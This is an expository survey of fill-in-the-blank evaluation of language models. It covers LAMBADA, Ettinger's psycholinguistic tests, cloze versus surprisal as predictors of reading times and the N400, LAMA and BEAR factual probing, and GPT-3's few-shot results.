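| Opening | Next word | Web text (%) | Students (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the winter and | spring | 66 | 40 |
| | summer | 4.2 | 32 |
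| | fall | 2.3 | 19 |
| It usually takes the | form | 34 | 1.5 |
| | cake | never | 8.3 |
| After a cup of | coffee | 39.6 | 28 |
| | tea | 39.1 | 61 |

A model that fitted this web text perfectly would reproduce the third column but mispredict the students' answers. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the two sets of figures was 0.52, and 0.59 when Smith and Levy used books instead of the web. The students' answers were more spread out than the continuations in the text, and they favored familiar words and words that the opening brings to mind. For example, writers usually say "fall and winter", so "fall" rarely follows "winter and", but "winter" still makes people think of "fall".

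### LAMBADA

A model can fill many blanks using only the few words just before them. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) collects blanks that require more context. In one passage, a couple recall their fear of losing a baby they hadn't planned, and the man asks, "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a ___?" Dozens of words fit that sentence on its own, but the rest of the conversation shows that the answer is "miscarriage".

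The passages come from unpublished novels, so knowing famous books doesn't help. The team first discarded every passage in which any of four simple language models gave the missing word a probability of 0.00175 or more. They then tested a sample of the rest on people. Two people, one after the other, had to guess the exact word from the whole passage. Up to ten others then saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each, and the team kept the passage if none of them found the word. About one in 25 of the passages shown to people passed, and the finished dataset has 10,022 passages.

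None of the language models that Paperno and colleagues tested in 2016 got more than 0.1% of the answers right. An LSTM got none, although it got 21.9% right on unfiltered passages from the same novels. Picking a capitalized word from the passage at random scored 7.3%, because nearly half of the answers are names. The team acknowledged that similar models were bound to do badly, because the filter had removed the passages that simple models could solve.

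The LSTM's score of zero also doesn't reflect its partial success, because accuracy counts only the first guess. The correct word's median rank was 324th among the 60,000 words in the LSTM's vocabulary, while random guessing would put it around 30,000th.

Later models did far better. OpenAI reported in 2019 that GPT-2 got 53% right. Many of its wrong answers were words that could continue the sentence but not end it, and filtering out common function words raised the score to 63%. In 2020 OpenAI reported 76% for GPT-3, and 86% when the prompt included solved examples.

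LAMBADA includes only passages where two people guessed the same missing word, so counting every other answer as wrong is fairer than in most cloze tests. But this filter also skewed the dataset toward answers that appear earlier in the passage. More than 80% do, compared with under 15% among all the passages shown to people, and fewer than one in ten answers are verbs. A high score therefore mostly shows that a model can work out which person or thing from earlier in the story belongs in the blank.

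### Ettinger's tests from brain experiments

LAMBADA combines many skills in a single score. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger 2019; journal version 2020) uses smaller tests that each depend on one kind of information. The sentences came from experiments on the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is stronger when the word is unexpected. The N400 usually matches people's cloze answers, but Ettinger chose experiments in which it did not reflect information that people use when they have time to think. Ettinger expected the same items to be hard for a model.

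The first set has 34 short passages that require common sense to complete. In one, a man can't get the red color off his face after a woman kisses him, and he asks her to stop wearing that ___. The expected word is "lipstick", and the wrong alternatives are "mascara", which is also makeup, and "bracelet". On average, 74% of people gave the expected word.

The second set has 88 sentences in which two people or animals swap roles. "Served" is a good continuation of "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had", but a poor one if "customer" and "waitress" change places. People's cloze answers reflect the swap, while their N400 to "served" is about the same in both orders. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) notes that the brain responds quickly when an experimenter replaces one of the nouns with a different one. The brain is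 slow to use the information about who did what.

The third set pairs 18 nouns with their categories, as in "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a bird", with an unrelated word such as "tree" as the alternative. In the original experiment, the N400 showed that people expected "bird" more than "tree" in both sentences, although "bird" makes the second one false.

Ettinger tested two sizes of BERT on sentences that ended in a blank. She checked whether the expected word was BERT's most probable word or among its five most probable, and whether the good word had a higher probability than the bad ones. For role reversal, the second check compared the probability of the same verb after the right word order and after the wrong one. A stricter version required a difference of more than 0.01.

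| Test | BERT | First guess right (%) | In first five (%) | Good word more probable (%) | By more than 0.01 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | smaller | 23.5 | 52.9 | 73.5 | 44.1 |
| | larger | 35.3 | 52.9 | 79.4 | 58.8 |
| Role reversal | smaller | 14.8 | 27.3 | 75.0 | 31.8 |
| | larger | 13.6 | 37.5 | 86.4 | 43.2 |
| Category, "is a" | smaller | 38.9 | 100 | 100 | all but one item |
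| | larger | 44.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Category, "is not a" | both | not scored | not scored | 0 | 0 |

On the first two sets, BERT usually gave the good word a higher probability than the bad one, but often by a tiny margin. In people's cloze answers, the average gap between the two words was about 0.74 for common sense and 0.23 for role reversal. Many of BERT's wrong guesses fit the last sentence but not the one before it. In one example, a man needs to cut lumber and asks to borrow his neighbor's ___. The larger BERT's top guesses were "car", "house" and "room".

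The result on the waitress sentences depends heavily on the choice of measure. The larger BERT's first guess was "served" in both orders, which is wrong for the reversed sentence. But its probability for "served" was 0.6 higher in the right order, a bigger difference than people typically show on these items.

Both models got every category sentence right with "is a" and every one wrong with "is not a". Their first guesses with "is a" were often wrong only because they repeated the noun, as in the true but uninformative "A daisy is a daisy".

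Ettinger also tried 16 items from a later brain study that varied how natural the sentences were. The larger BERT gave the true word the higher probability in every natural negative sentence, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", but in none of the less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins aren't very bad". Ettinger suspected that the natural statements were more common in BERT's training text.

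The 0% is therefore weak evidence that BERT could not process "not" at all. People have little reason to write "A robin is not a tree", so training a model to predict text does little to make it predict "tree" there. As Ettinger pointed out, negation often does little to narrow down the next word, so training on word prediction may not teach a model how negation changes what is true. BERT's preference for "bird" in both sentences also matched people's N400 responses, though not their knowledge of what is true.

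### Larger sets and later models

The original negation set has only 18 nouns, so each one accounts for almost 6 percentage points of the score. Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, used GPT-3 to write more items, increasing the negation set from 18 sentence pairs to 750 and the role-reversal set from 44 to 750. They tested 22 models, which scored 20–57% lower than on the original sets. BERT, however, was much more sensitive to negation than the original 0% had suggested. GPT-3 solved only 24.6% of the role-reversal items, although it had written them all. Some of the drop could come from the new items, since sentences written by a model are probably less carefully controlled than those written by psycholinguists.

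A model might also answer "bird" because the stored fact that robins are birds outweighs the effect of "not". *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) raises this possibility and proposes a test designed to avoid it. The test includes controls because adding a word like "really" can also change a model's answer. Of the four models examined in detail, only the large version of RoBERTa did reasonably well. The larger BERT passed the basic test but failed the controls, so its apparent sensitivity to "not" may have been a reaction to any extra word.

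Negation still causes errors in 2026. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares the probabilities of two answers before and after negating the prompt. Most models were nearly perfect on the affirmative prompts, and all were significantly worse on the negated ones. But negation did shift the answers' relative probabilities in a consistent direction, even when the shift was too small to make the right answer more likely. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that when factual questions were negated, recent models, including commercial ones, repeated the original answer in 37–71% of cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

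### One blank, many answers

Most blanks have several good answers, so a test that accepts only one reveals little about a model's other predictions. Jacobs and colleagues compared models with people on 3,085 sentences, each completed by at least 100 people. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people most often answered "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". In Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same text, the smallest model tested ranked "lot" first and a larger one ranked "swarm" first. Across all the sentences, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model ranked people's most common answer first only 28% of the time.

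Larger models match people's answers more closely. Among the Pythia models that Jacobs and Grobol (2026) tested in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, the largest, with 2.8 billion parameters, had the highest correlation with people's answers, at 0.49. But it still spread its probability too widely, assigning only about 0.25 to words that three out of four people gave. This could be partly because a model divides its probability among tens of thousands of tokens, while people produce only a few different answers. But even when Jacobs and Grobol counted only words that people had given, the model assigned most of them too little probability. The largest model they tested is tiny by 2026 standards, so these results don't show how well today's leading models match people.

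The agreement also depends on which words researchers include. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* cites a correlation of 0.72 between people's cloze responses and the largest GPT-2's predictions, but only for words that more than 5% of people gave.

Answers longer than one token are also hard to score. Jacobs and Grobol scored only the first token of each human answer. About half of the answers were a single token, but for the bees sentence one of the largest model's top predictions was just "h", which could begin "hive" or many other words. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a word isn't quite right either. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, describe a model that splits "carpet" into "car" and "pet". With simple multiplication, "carpet" could never be more probable than "car", even in a sentence about flooring. They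 correct for this by including the probability that the word ends after its last token.

Ettinger dropped items whose expected word was not a single token for BERT, which reduced the common-sense set from 40 items to 34 and the role-reversal set from 120 sentences to 88. This simplified scoring but left out the rarer words that models tend to split.

Human cloze scores have a similar weakness. If half the participants write "couch" and half write "sofa", each word gets a score of 0.50, although everyone expected the same piece of furniture. In *When Meaning Matters Most*, Arkhipova, Lopopolo and colleagues (2025) count shared features of meaning instead of exact words. Nair and Oh report that this kind of score has predicted processing difficulty better than language model probabilities.

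### Predicting reading times and the N400

A model's probabilities can differ from people's cloze answers and still be closer than those answers to what people expect while reading, since the cloze task gives people time to reflect. Researchers test this by comparing how well the two measures predict reading times or the N400.

Smith and Levy had 38 students read sentences built from the openings in their first experiment. Cloze probability helped predict reading times even after they controlled for how often the word followed the opening in web text, while web frequency added nothing once they controlled for cloze. So at least some of the mismatch between people and text seems to come from what readers expect, rather than from how they answer cloze questions. The evidence was weaker with the book data, where the advantage of cloze was no longer statistically significant after further controls.

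Neural language models did better than these simple counts. *So Cloze yet so Far* (Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen, 2021) used N400 recordings from an experiment with 334 participants and cloze answers from 30 people per sentence. Surprisal from GPT-3 and two masked models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, predicted the N400 better than the cloze answers did. Surprisal from BERT did about as well as cloze, while surprisal from GPT-2, Transformer-XL and two older networks did worse. The comparison favored cloze because it excluded every word that nobody had given as a cloze answer.

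Cloze probability can't distinguish between words that nobody writes. Michaelov and colleagues give the example "Jack studied medicine in a university and works as a", which people complete with "doctor". Nobody writes "patient" or "tenant", so both have a cloze probability of zero, but "patient" produces a weaker N400 than "tenant". Surprisal from even fairly simple neural models reflects this difference. In *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025) attribute part of such success to simple association between words, like that between "medicine" and "patient". They found that surprisal accounts for only part of the reduction in the N400.

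Nair and Oh investigated why models predict reading behavior better than cloze tests do. In their comparison, surprisal from the small GPT-2 was better than cloze on all four eye-tracking measures, but not clearly different on two measures from experiments where people pressed a key to see each word. GPT-2's advantage disappeared when they calculated its probabilities from a random sample of its words, with as many words for each blank as there had been human answers, typically between 40 and 90. The advantage also shrank when they grouped words with similar meanings or removed rare words from GPT-2's predictions. Much of the weakness of cloze may therefore come from asking too few people.

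The best predictor of the N400 also depends on the reader's task. Schulz, Nakamura and colleagues tested this in German in *The predictive power of Cloze probability vs. LLM surprisal for N400 amplitude*. They found that surprisal from a German language model was the best predictor when people read for comprehension. Cloze was better when people also had to complete a sentence after each trial, probably because this led them to commit to a particular word. Cloze was also the most reliable predictor of difficulty in *Cloze, Frequency, Surprisal, or Plausibility?* (2026), which covers 11 types of sentences, including garden path sentences.

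Language models that predict text better are not always better guides to human reading. Michaelov and Bergen (2026) report that as models improve at word prediction, they better model the N400, a brain response to words, but not reading time. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that the best models for reading time are those whose predictions most resemble counts of short word sequences. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that current models predict upcoming words much better than human readers can because they have far more training text and remember both that text and the current passage better. They recommend building models whose memory is closer to people's.

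## Fill-in-the-blank tests of factual knowledge, from 2019

In most LAMBADA passages, a reader can find the missing word in the story. The sentence "Dante was born in ___" comes without a story, so it seems that a model can fill in "Florence" only if it learned the fact from its training text. In 2019, a group at Facebook AI Research and University College London proposed using such blanks to look up facts in a language model, as a program does in a knowledge base, a structured collection of facts such as Wikidata. Building a knowledge base from text takes several processing steps, and a mistake in one carries over to the next. Language models could be an alternative if they store the same facts simply by learning to predict text. But other researchers soon found several ways a model could fill in the blank without having learned the fact.

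### The LAMA test

The group's test, LAMA (short for "language model analysis"), appeared in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019). It treats each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Dante", "born in" and "Florence". The researcher then takes these steps:

1. Write a template for the relation, such as "[subject] was born in [object]".
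2. Insert the subject and leave the object blank, as in "Dante was born in ___".
3. Rank about 21,000 tokens by the probability that the model gives them in the blank. These are the tokens that all the tested models have in common, so no model has a longer list to choose from.
4. Count the fact as known if the correct object comes first.

Petroni and colleagues use "precision at one" to mean the share of facts for which a model gives the correct answer the highest probability. For "Adolphe Adam died in", the larger BERT gave the correct answer, "Paris", a probability of about 0.61, and its next choice, "London", 0.03. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in", it gave "Rome" and "Florence" about 0.17 each, with "Rome" slightly higher. The correct answer was "Florence", so this counted as a failure.

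The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts from Wikidata, covering 41 relations. The table compares BERT's scores on it with those of two other methods. One always gives the most common answer for the relation, and the other is a relation extractor, a program trained to pull facts out of sentences. Petroni and colleagues gave the extractor Wikipedia sentences that state the facts and helped it match names.

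| Type of relation | Facts | Most common answer (%) | Relation extractor (%) | Smaller BERT (%) | Larger BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object per subject, not shared (capital) | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| Many subjects share an object (place of birth) | 20,006 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Many subjects, many objects (shares a border with) | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
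| All | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.3 |

BERT did almost as well as the extractor without seeing the sentences during the test. Petroni and colleagues suggested that models trained on more text might become an alternative to knowledge bases extracted from text. They also warned that BERT might have learned only which words tend to occur together. The third column supports this warning, since the larger BERT did barely better on the last type of relation than a method that ignores the subject.

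Petroni and colleagues considered their scores a lower bound on what a model knows, because a different template might bring out facts that the first one missed. The scores are a lower bound only if every correct answer comes from knowledge.

### Guessing from the name or the template

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, describe a quiz player who correctly says that the native language of the actor Jean Marais is French. The player then answers "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The player probably guessed from the actors' names both times. The smaller BERT gave the same two answers. It also gave Albanian, Spanish and English as the native languages of three other French-speaking actors.

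To measure how much such guesses had added to BERT's scores, Poerner and colleagues removed questions from LAMA with two filters. One removed every question whose answer was part of the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. It removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. The other filter covered questions about people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death. For each part of a person's name, they had BERT complete a sentence like "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". They removed the original question if its answer was among BERT's first three guesses.

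The smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. The larger BERT's fell from 30.6% to 23.0%. These drops are unlikely to mean that the remaining questions were simply harder, because Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that received a learned code for each person or thing instead of the name, and its score only fell from 29.1% to 28.2%. BERT may still have known some of the facts that the filters removed, since a model can both know Marais's language and associate "Jean" with French.

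The template can also suggest an answer. More than half of LAMA's questions about native languages have the answer "French", so a model that usually answers "French" will do well on them. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021), Cao, Lin and colleagues made a new set of questions with the same 41 relations, in which each possible answer to a relation was correct equally often. The larger BERT's score fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the new set.

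BERT often gave the same few answers in both LAMA and the new set. On average, a relation's five most common correct answers covered 48% of the questions in LAMA but only 8% in the new set. BERT gave one of its five most common answers to 58% of the questions in LAMA and 52% in the new set. Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well, leaving prompts such as "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, the probabilities BERT assigned in the second blank had a correlation above 0.6 with its answers when it could see the subjects.

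Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing", meaning that the template suggests a range of answers and the subject only moderately influences the choice. Always giving the same answer would have scored only about 1.7% on the new set, while BERT scored 16.5%, so the subject did have some influence.

### Better wording, or a better guess?

LAMA's scores could understate BERT's factual knowledge if the templates were poorly worded. For example, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that BERT completed "DirectX is developed by ___" with "Intel", but completed "___ released the DirectX" correctly with "Microsoft".

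They collected new wordings from Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object of a known fact, and made others by translating templates into German and back. They then used a separate set of facts to choose the best wording for each relation, which raised the smaller BERT's score from 31.1% to 34.1% and the larger one's from 32.3% to 39.4%. Weighted combinations of several wordings raised the scores further, to 39.6% and 43.9% respectively. A one-word change, from "plays in" to "plays at", in the template about athletes' positions raised the score on that relation by 23.2 percentage points.

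Cao and colleagues found that many of the better wordings worked because they suggested answers that were common in LAMA. The template "x used to work in y" produced the correct work location 11.0% of the time, while "x was born in y", which doesn't mention work, did so 40.3% of the time. For citizenship, "x returned to y" scored 43.6% and the original "x is y citizen" scored zero.

Other researchers used programs to search for the best prompt, whether or not it made sense. For the position a person held, one program produced "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", which was placed between the person's name and the blank. With this prompt, BERT predicted "bishop" for every question about positions held.

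Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the words of the prompt with lists of numbers, which they adjusted to maximize BERT's correct answers on a set of training facts. Their method, OptiPrompt, raised the smaller BERT's score on LAMA to 48.6%. None of the training facts were in LAMA, but they followed similar patterns. A simple word-counting program trained on the same facts got 24.6% of LAMA right without any language model. For example, it learned that organizations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA.

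To test whether the prompts could have learned such patterns too, Zhong and colleagues repeated the procedure with a copy of BERT whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing from text. OptiPrompt still obtained some correct answers from it, mostly by finding a prompt that produced the most common answer. Zhong and colleagues then divided the facts into those they could predict from the training facts alone and those they could not.

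| Prompt | All facts (%) | Predictable facts (%) | Other facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA's templates | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues' best single wordings | 34.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| Automatic search for words | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

OptiPrompt improved on LAMA's templates by 17.5 points overall, but by only 8.7 points on the facts in the last column. Some of its improvement therefore probably came from drawing out knowledge the templates had missed. Zhong and colleagues could not be sure, because those facts might be predictable in some way they had not tried. The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) also says it is unclear whether optimized prompts add new knowledge to the models.

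### The same fact in different words

A model that knows where someone was born should give the same answer however the question is phrased. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tested this in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), using 328 wordings of 38 relations. They restricted the models' answers to the objects that appeared in the dataset for each relation, which made the task easier than LAMA. Even so, for the Dutch politician Adriaan Pauw, the larger BERT correctly completed "was born in" with "Amsterdam", but completed "is native to" with "Madagascar" and a third wording with "Luxembourg".

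Elazar and colleagues checked every pair of wordings for each fact, and the larger BERT gave the same answer to both in 61.1% of cases. Its accuracy depended heavily on how many wordings it had to get right:

| Condition for counting a fact as known | Larger BERT (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct with at least one wording | 65.7 |
| Correct with LAMA's template | 48.1 |
| Correct with every wording | 29.5 |

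The first condition is too generous, because each extra wording gives a guessing model another chance to be right. The last may be too strict, because one awkward wording is enough for a model to fail on a fact. Consistency alone is also weak evidence of knowledge. Always giving the most common answer is perfectly consistent and was right 23.1% of the time. BERT wrongly named Microsoft as the developer of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues show.

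Further training can make a model more consistent. Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller BERT to give matching answers across different wordings of three relations. On 25 other relations, the share of facts it got right with every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. Wording also affects multiple-choice tests. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that rewording only the correct answers could raise a model's score.

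### Adding "not", or a misleading word

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) added "not" to LAMA's sentences, as Ettinger had done with a much smaller set. For relations in which many subjects share an object, the larger BERT model gave the same first answer with and without "not" 45.0% of the time. ELMo, an older model, did so 89.4% of the time. BERT gave "fly" a probability of about 0.61 after "Birds can" and 0.74 after "Birds cannot".

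Kassner and Schütze also trained a new copy of BERT on an artificial set of sentences, half of them negative. It learned about 90% of the sentences it saw but got only 20% of new ones right. After further training on sentences labeled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. So BERT could learn what "not" does, but did not learn it just by predicting words. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, gave BERT and RoBERTa further training without labeled sentences, which improved results on nine tests, including the negated version of LAMA. In one of the two training tasks, the models learned to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation.

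The other change was to put a misleading word before the sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", which BERT completed with "talk". Kassner and Schütze used only questions that the larger BERT had answered correctly. The table shows how many of these questions the model got wrong once the misleading word was added, for relations in which many subjects share an object.

| What came before "Munich is located in ___" | Example | Correct answers lost (%) |
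|---|---|---|
| A random word | Dinosaurs? | 22.1 |
| The answer to another question about the relation | Somalia? | 48.3 |
| A wrong answer that BERT had ranked high | Prussia? | 59.9 |
| The same word, then 20 neutral sentences | Prussia? "Good to know." … | 41.2 |

Adding a wrong answer that BERT had ranked high to questions about birthplaces made it lose 99.5% of its correct answers. Kassner and Schütze assumed that people would ignore the extra word, but did not test this. Repeating a recent word is also often a good way to predict text, because writers tend to stay on a topic. The losses therefore show that recent words can outweigh whatever BERT had stored, not that it lacked the facts.

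### Comparing whole statements

LAMA itself also had flaws. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, point out that its answers must be single tokens, although RoBERTa splits 88% of country names into several. "Antarctica" is the right answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about continents, because many of them are about obscure islands near Antarctica. Petroni and colleagues tried to leave other correct answers out of the ranking, but according to Wiland and colleagues, LAMA still counts "Denmark" as an error when the expected answer for a country that borders Germany is "Poland".

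The BEAR test gives the model a set of complete statements instead of a sentence with a blank. The statement with the highest string probability is taken as the model's answer. For masked models, the test uses pseudo-likelihood instead, with Kauf and Ivanova's correction. This method allows answers with any number of tokens and lets researchers test masked and left-to-right models on the same questions.

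Wiland and colleagues illustrate the method with the capital of Uganda. The last column converts their scores into shares that add up to one.

| Statement | Log probability | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 | 0.65 |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 | 0.26 |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 | 0.07 |
| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 | 0.02 |

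"Kampala" wins, so the model passes. As with minimal pairs, though, a rare or long name can lower a statement's score.

Each of BEAR's 7,731 facts has one correct answer, and the answers to each relation are evenly distributed. Wiland and colleagues removed subjects whose names gave the answer away and relations likely to change over time, such as where someone lives. They also favored subjects with Wikipedia pages in several languages, because these are more likely to appear elsewhere in a model's training data. However, random guessing would be right about 15% of the time, more often than in LAMA, because most relations have only six or seven possible answers on average.

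### Templates that break the grammar

Some of LAMA's templates produce ungrammatical sentences. For citizenship, the expected answer to "Jens Evensen is ___ citizen" is "Norway". In an example from Zhong and colleagues, BERT answered "Danish", which is the wrong nationality but is an adjective, as the sentence requires. This may help explain why the template scored zero in Cao and colleagues' comparison.

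The problem is worse in languages where words change form more often. The multilingual version of LAMA combines templates and names that were translated separately, so its Russian sentence about the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya uses a masculine form of "was born". Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, tested a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on these sentences and on versions that Google Translate had translated whole. With the whole-sentence translations, the model's score rose from 57.9% to 67.0% in Czech, from 51.2% to 58.6% in Russian and from 48.8% to 52.5% in Ukrainian, but hardly changed in Croatian.

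Translating whole sentences can improve word choice as well as grammar, so the gains may not come from grammar alone. Either way, a lower score in Czech than in English doesn't necessarily mean the model knows fewer facts in Czech.

### Confidence in an answer

LAMA and BEAR score a correct answer the same whether the model's confidence in it is high or low. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) used BEAR to test whether models' confidence matches their accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

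The simplest measure of confidence is the winning answer's share, 0.65 for "Kampala" in the example above. Another is its lead over the runner-up, 0.38 here. A third uses five wordings of the same statement. It adds up the winning answer's shares in the wordings where it came first and divides by five, so disagreement between wordings lowers the confidence. If "Kampala" won in only three wordings, with a share of 0.65 each time, the confidence would be 0.39.

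Kissling and colleagues then grouped each model's answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The table shows the average gap in percentage points.

| Model | Winning share | Lead over runner-up | Five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT | 45.2 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| Larger RoBERTa | 44.1 | 29.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 19.3 | 11.7 | 5.3 |
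| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 11.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

Most of the models were overconfident, especially the masked ones. Using several wordings reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy for every model in the table, so inconsistency across wordings helps to identify unreliable answers.

A well-calibrated model can still be guessing. Suppose a model always guesses a person's native language from the name, with a confidence of 0.7, and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated even if it has learned no facts about any of these people.

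### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

A model could answer BEAR's question about Uganda correctly just by associating both Kampala and Uganda with Africa, because the three wrong answers are all cities outside Africa. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) chose wrong answers that make such shortcuts less useful. For a capital, these were the country's largest other city, the capitals of neighboring countries, and cities with similar names, so a question about Uganda might include Nairobi and Kigali.

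They also controlled what the model had read, to test whether a model that had learned a fact in English could give it in Persian. They trained a small English model further on Persian text, after removing information about 500 facts. In one version, they removed every sentence that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, such as Einstein and Princeton, where he died. In a stricter version, they removed every sentence that mentioned the subject. To check that any effect didn't come from having less text, they also made a version with a similar amount removed at random but every sentence about the facts kept.

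Most of the facts the model knew in English did not carry over to Persian under the strictest conditions. The model scored much better against randomly picked wrong answers than against carefully chosen ones. Removing only the sentences with both names did not remove all trace of a fact, perhaps because texts often state a fact across two sentences and use "he" or "she" in the second.

Researchers can use this method to test where an answer comes from instead of inferring it from the answer alone. But it requires training new models, which is expensive, and Oji and colleagues' model has only 572 million parameters. An earlier paper, *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022), also looked for causal links between models' answers and their training data.

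Another approach is to look inside the model. Oji and colleagues cite evidence from Saynova and colleagues (2025) that recalling a fact, using a shortcut and guessing involve different mechanisms in a model. If so, researchers might be able to tell a recalled answer from a lucky guess even when the two answers are identical.

### When a correct answer shows knowledge

Under Petroni and colleagues' definition, a model knows a fact if it fills in the blank correctly. By that definition, a quiz player who guesses people's native languages from the sound of their names would know Jean Marais's native language. A better definition would also require the answer to depend on the fact. The player's answer doesn't, because the player would also say "Italian" for a French actor with an Italian-sounding name.

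Someone who has never heard of the Apple Watch can tell who makes it from the clue in its name, and many people would call that knowledge. A first name is a much less reliable clue to someone's language. It matters whether the model would still be right about subjects for which the clue is misleading.

By this standard, there is a good case that BERT knew many capital cities. On LAMA's questions about capitals, always giving the same answer scored 1.8%, and Zhong and colleagues' word-counting program scored 0.3%. The larger BERT scored 74.5% with a single template. In Elazar and colleagues' experiment, it gave the same answer to both wordings of a question about capitals 92% of the time, compared with 44% for questions about who owns what. A misleading word made it lose 30.1% of its correct answers about capitals, far fewer than for birthplaces. The case is much weaker for native languages,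 where guessing from a person's name or giving the most common answer is often right.

These results are about sets of facts, so they can't establish that BERT knew any particular capital, since any single answer might be a lucky guess. The best evidence that a model knows a particular fact would be that it chooses the right answer over close alternatives in several wordings of the prompt, and gives different answers for similar subjects.

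Poor templates can make a model's LAMA score too low, but the score is not a lower bound on what the model knows, because the model can also guess answers correctly.

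## Few-shot prompting, from 2020

Four solved examples can more than double a model's score on LAMA. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested GPT-3 on the LAMA questions that end with the blank. The largest version answered 23.5% of them correctly with no examples and 62.0% with four. The examples stated facts about other people and places, so GPT-3 can't have learned the tested facts from them.

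OpenAI had tried few-shot prompting with GPT-2, but first studied it systematically with GPT-3 in 2020. If examples in the prompt raise a model's score by teaching it a skill, the higher score overstates what the model knew beforehand, but if they only show it which task to do, the score without examples understated what it knew.

### GPT-3 with and without examples

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a model to each task by training it further on thousands of labeled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, wanted to avoid this because labeled data is expensive, a model can learn shortcuts that work only on that data, and people often need just an instruction or a couple of examples to do a task. The team left GPT-3's weights unchanged and tested the model with an instruction alone (zero-shot), one demonstration (one-shot), and as many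 demonstrations as would fit into 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot).

One of the tests, COPA, asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. A prompt with two demonstrations could look like this, where the first two lines are invented and the third is a real test item:

- The ice cream melted because the freezer was broken.
- The runner drank a liter of water because the day was hot.
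- My body cast a shadow over the grass because

The possible endings are "the sun was rising" and "the grass was cut". GPT-3 doesn't have to write anything. The researcher adds each ending to the prompt in turn and reads off the probability of every token in it. With made-up probabilities, and one token per word, the scores might be:

| Ending | Token probabilities | Sum of logs (base 2) | Average per token |
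|---|---|---|---|
| the sun was rising | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.125 | −7 | −1.75 |
| the grass was cut | 0.5, 0.125, 0.5, 0.03125 | −10 | −2.5 |

The correct ending has the higher average, so the model passes. Averaging keeps a long ending from scoring lower just because it has more tokens. Some endings are likely whatever the question. To correct for this on three other datasets, the team divided an ending's probability after the question by its probability after only the word "Answer:". For tasks without fixed options, GPT-3 generated an answer and the team compared it with the correct one.

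| Task | No demonstrations (%) | One (%) | Many (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| General knowledge (WebQuestions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Remove symbols from between letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Undo rotated letters ("lyinevitab") | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Read a word backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

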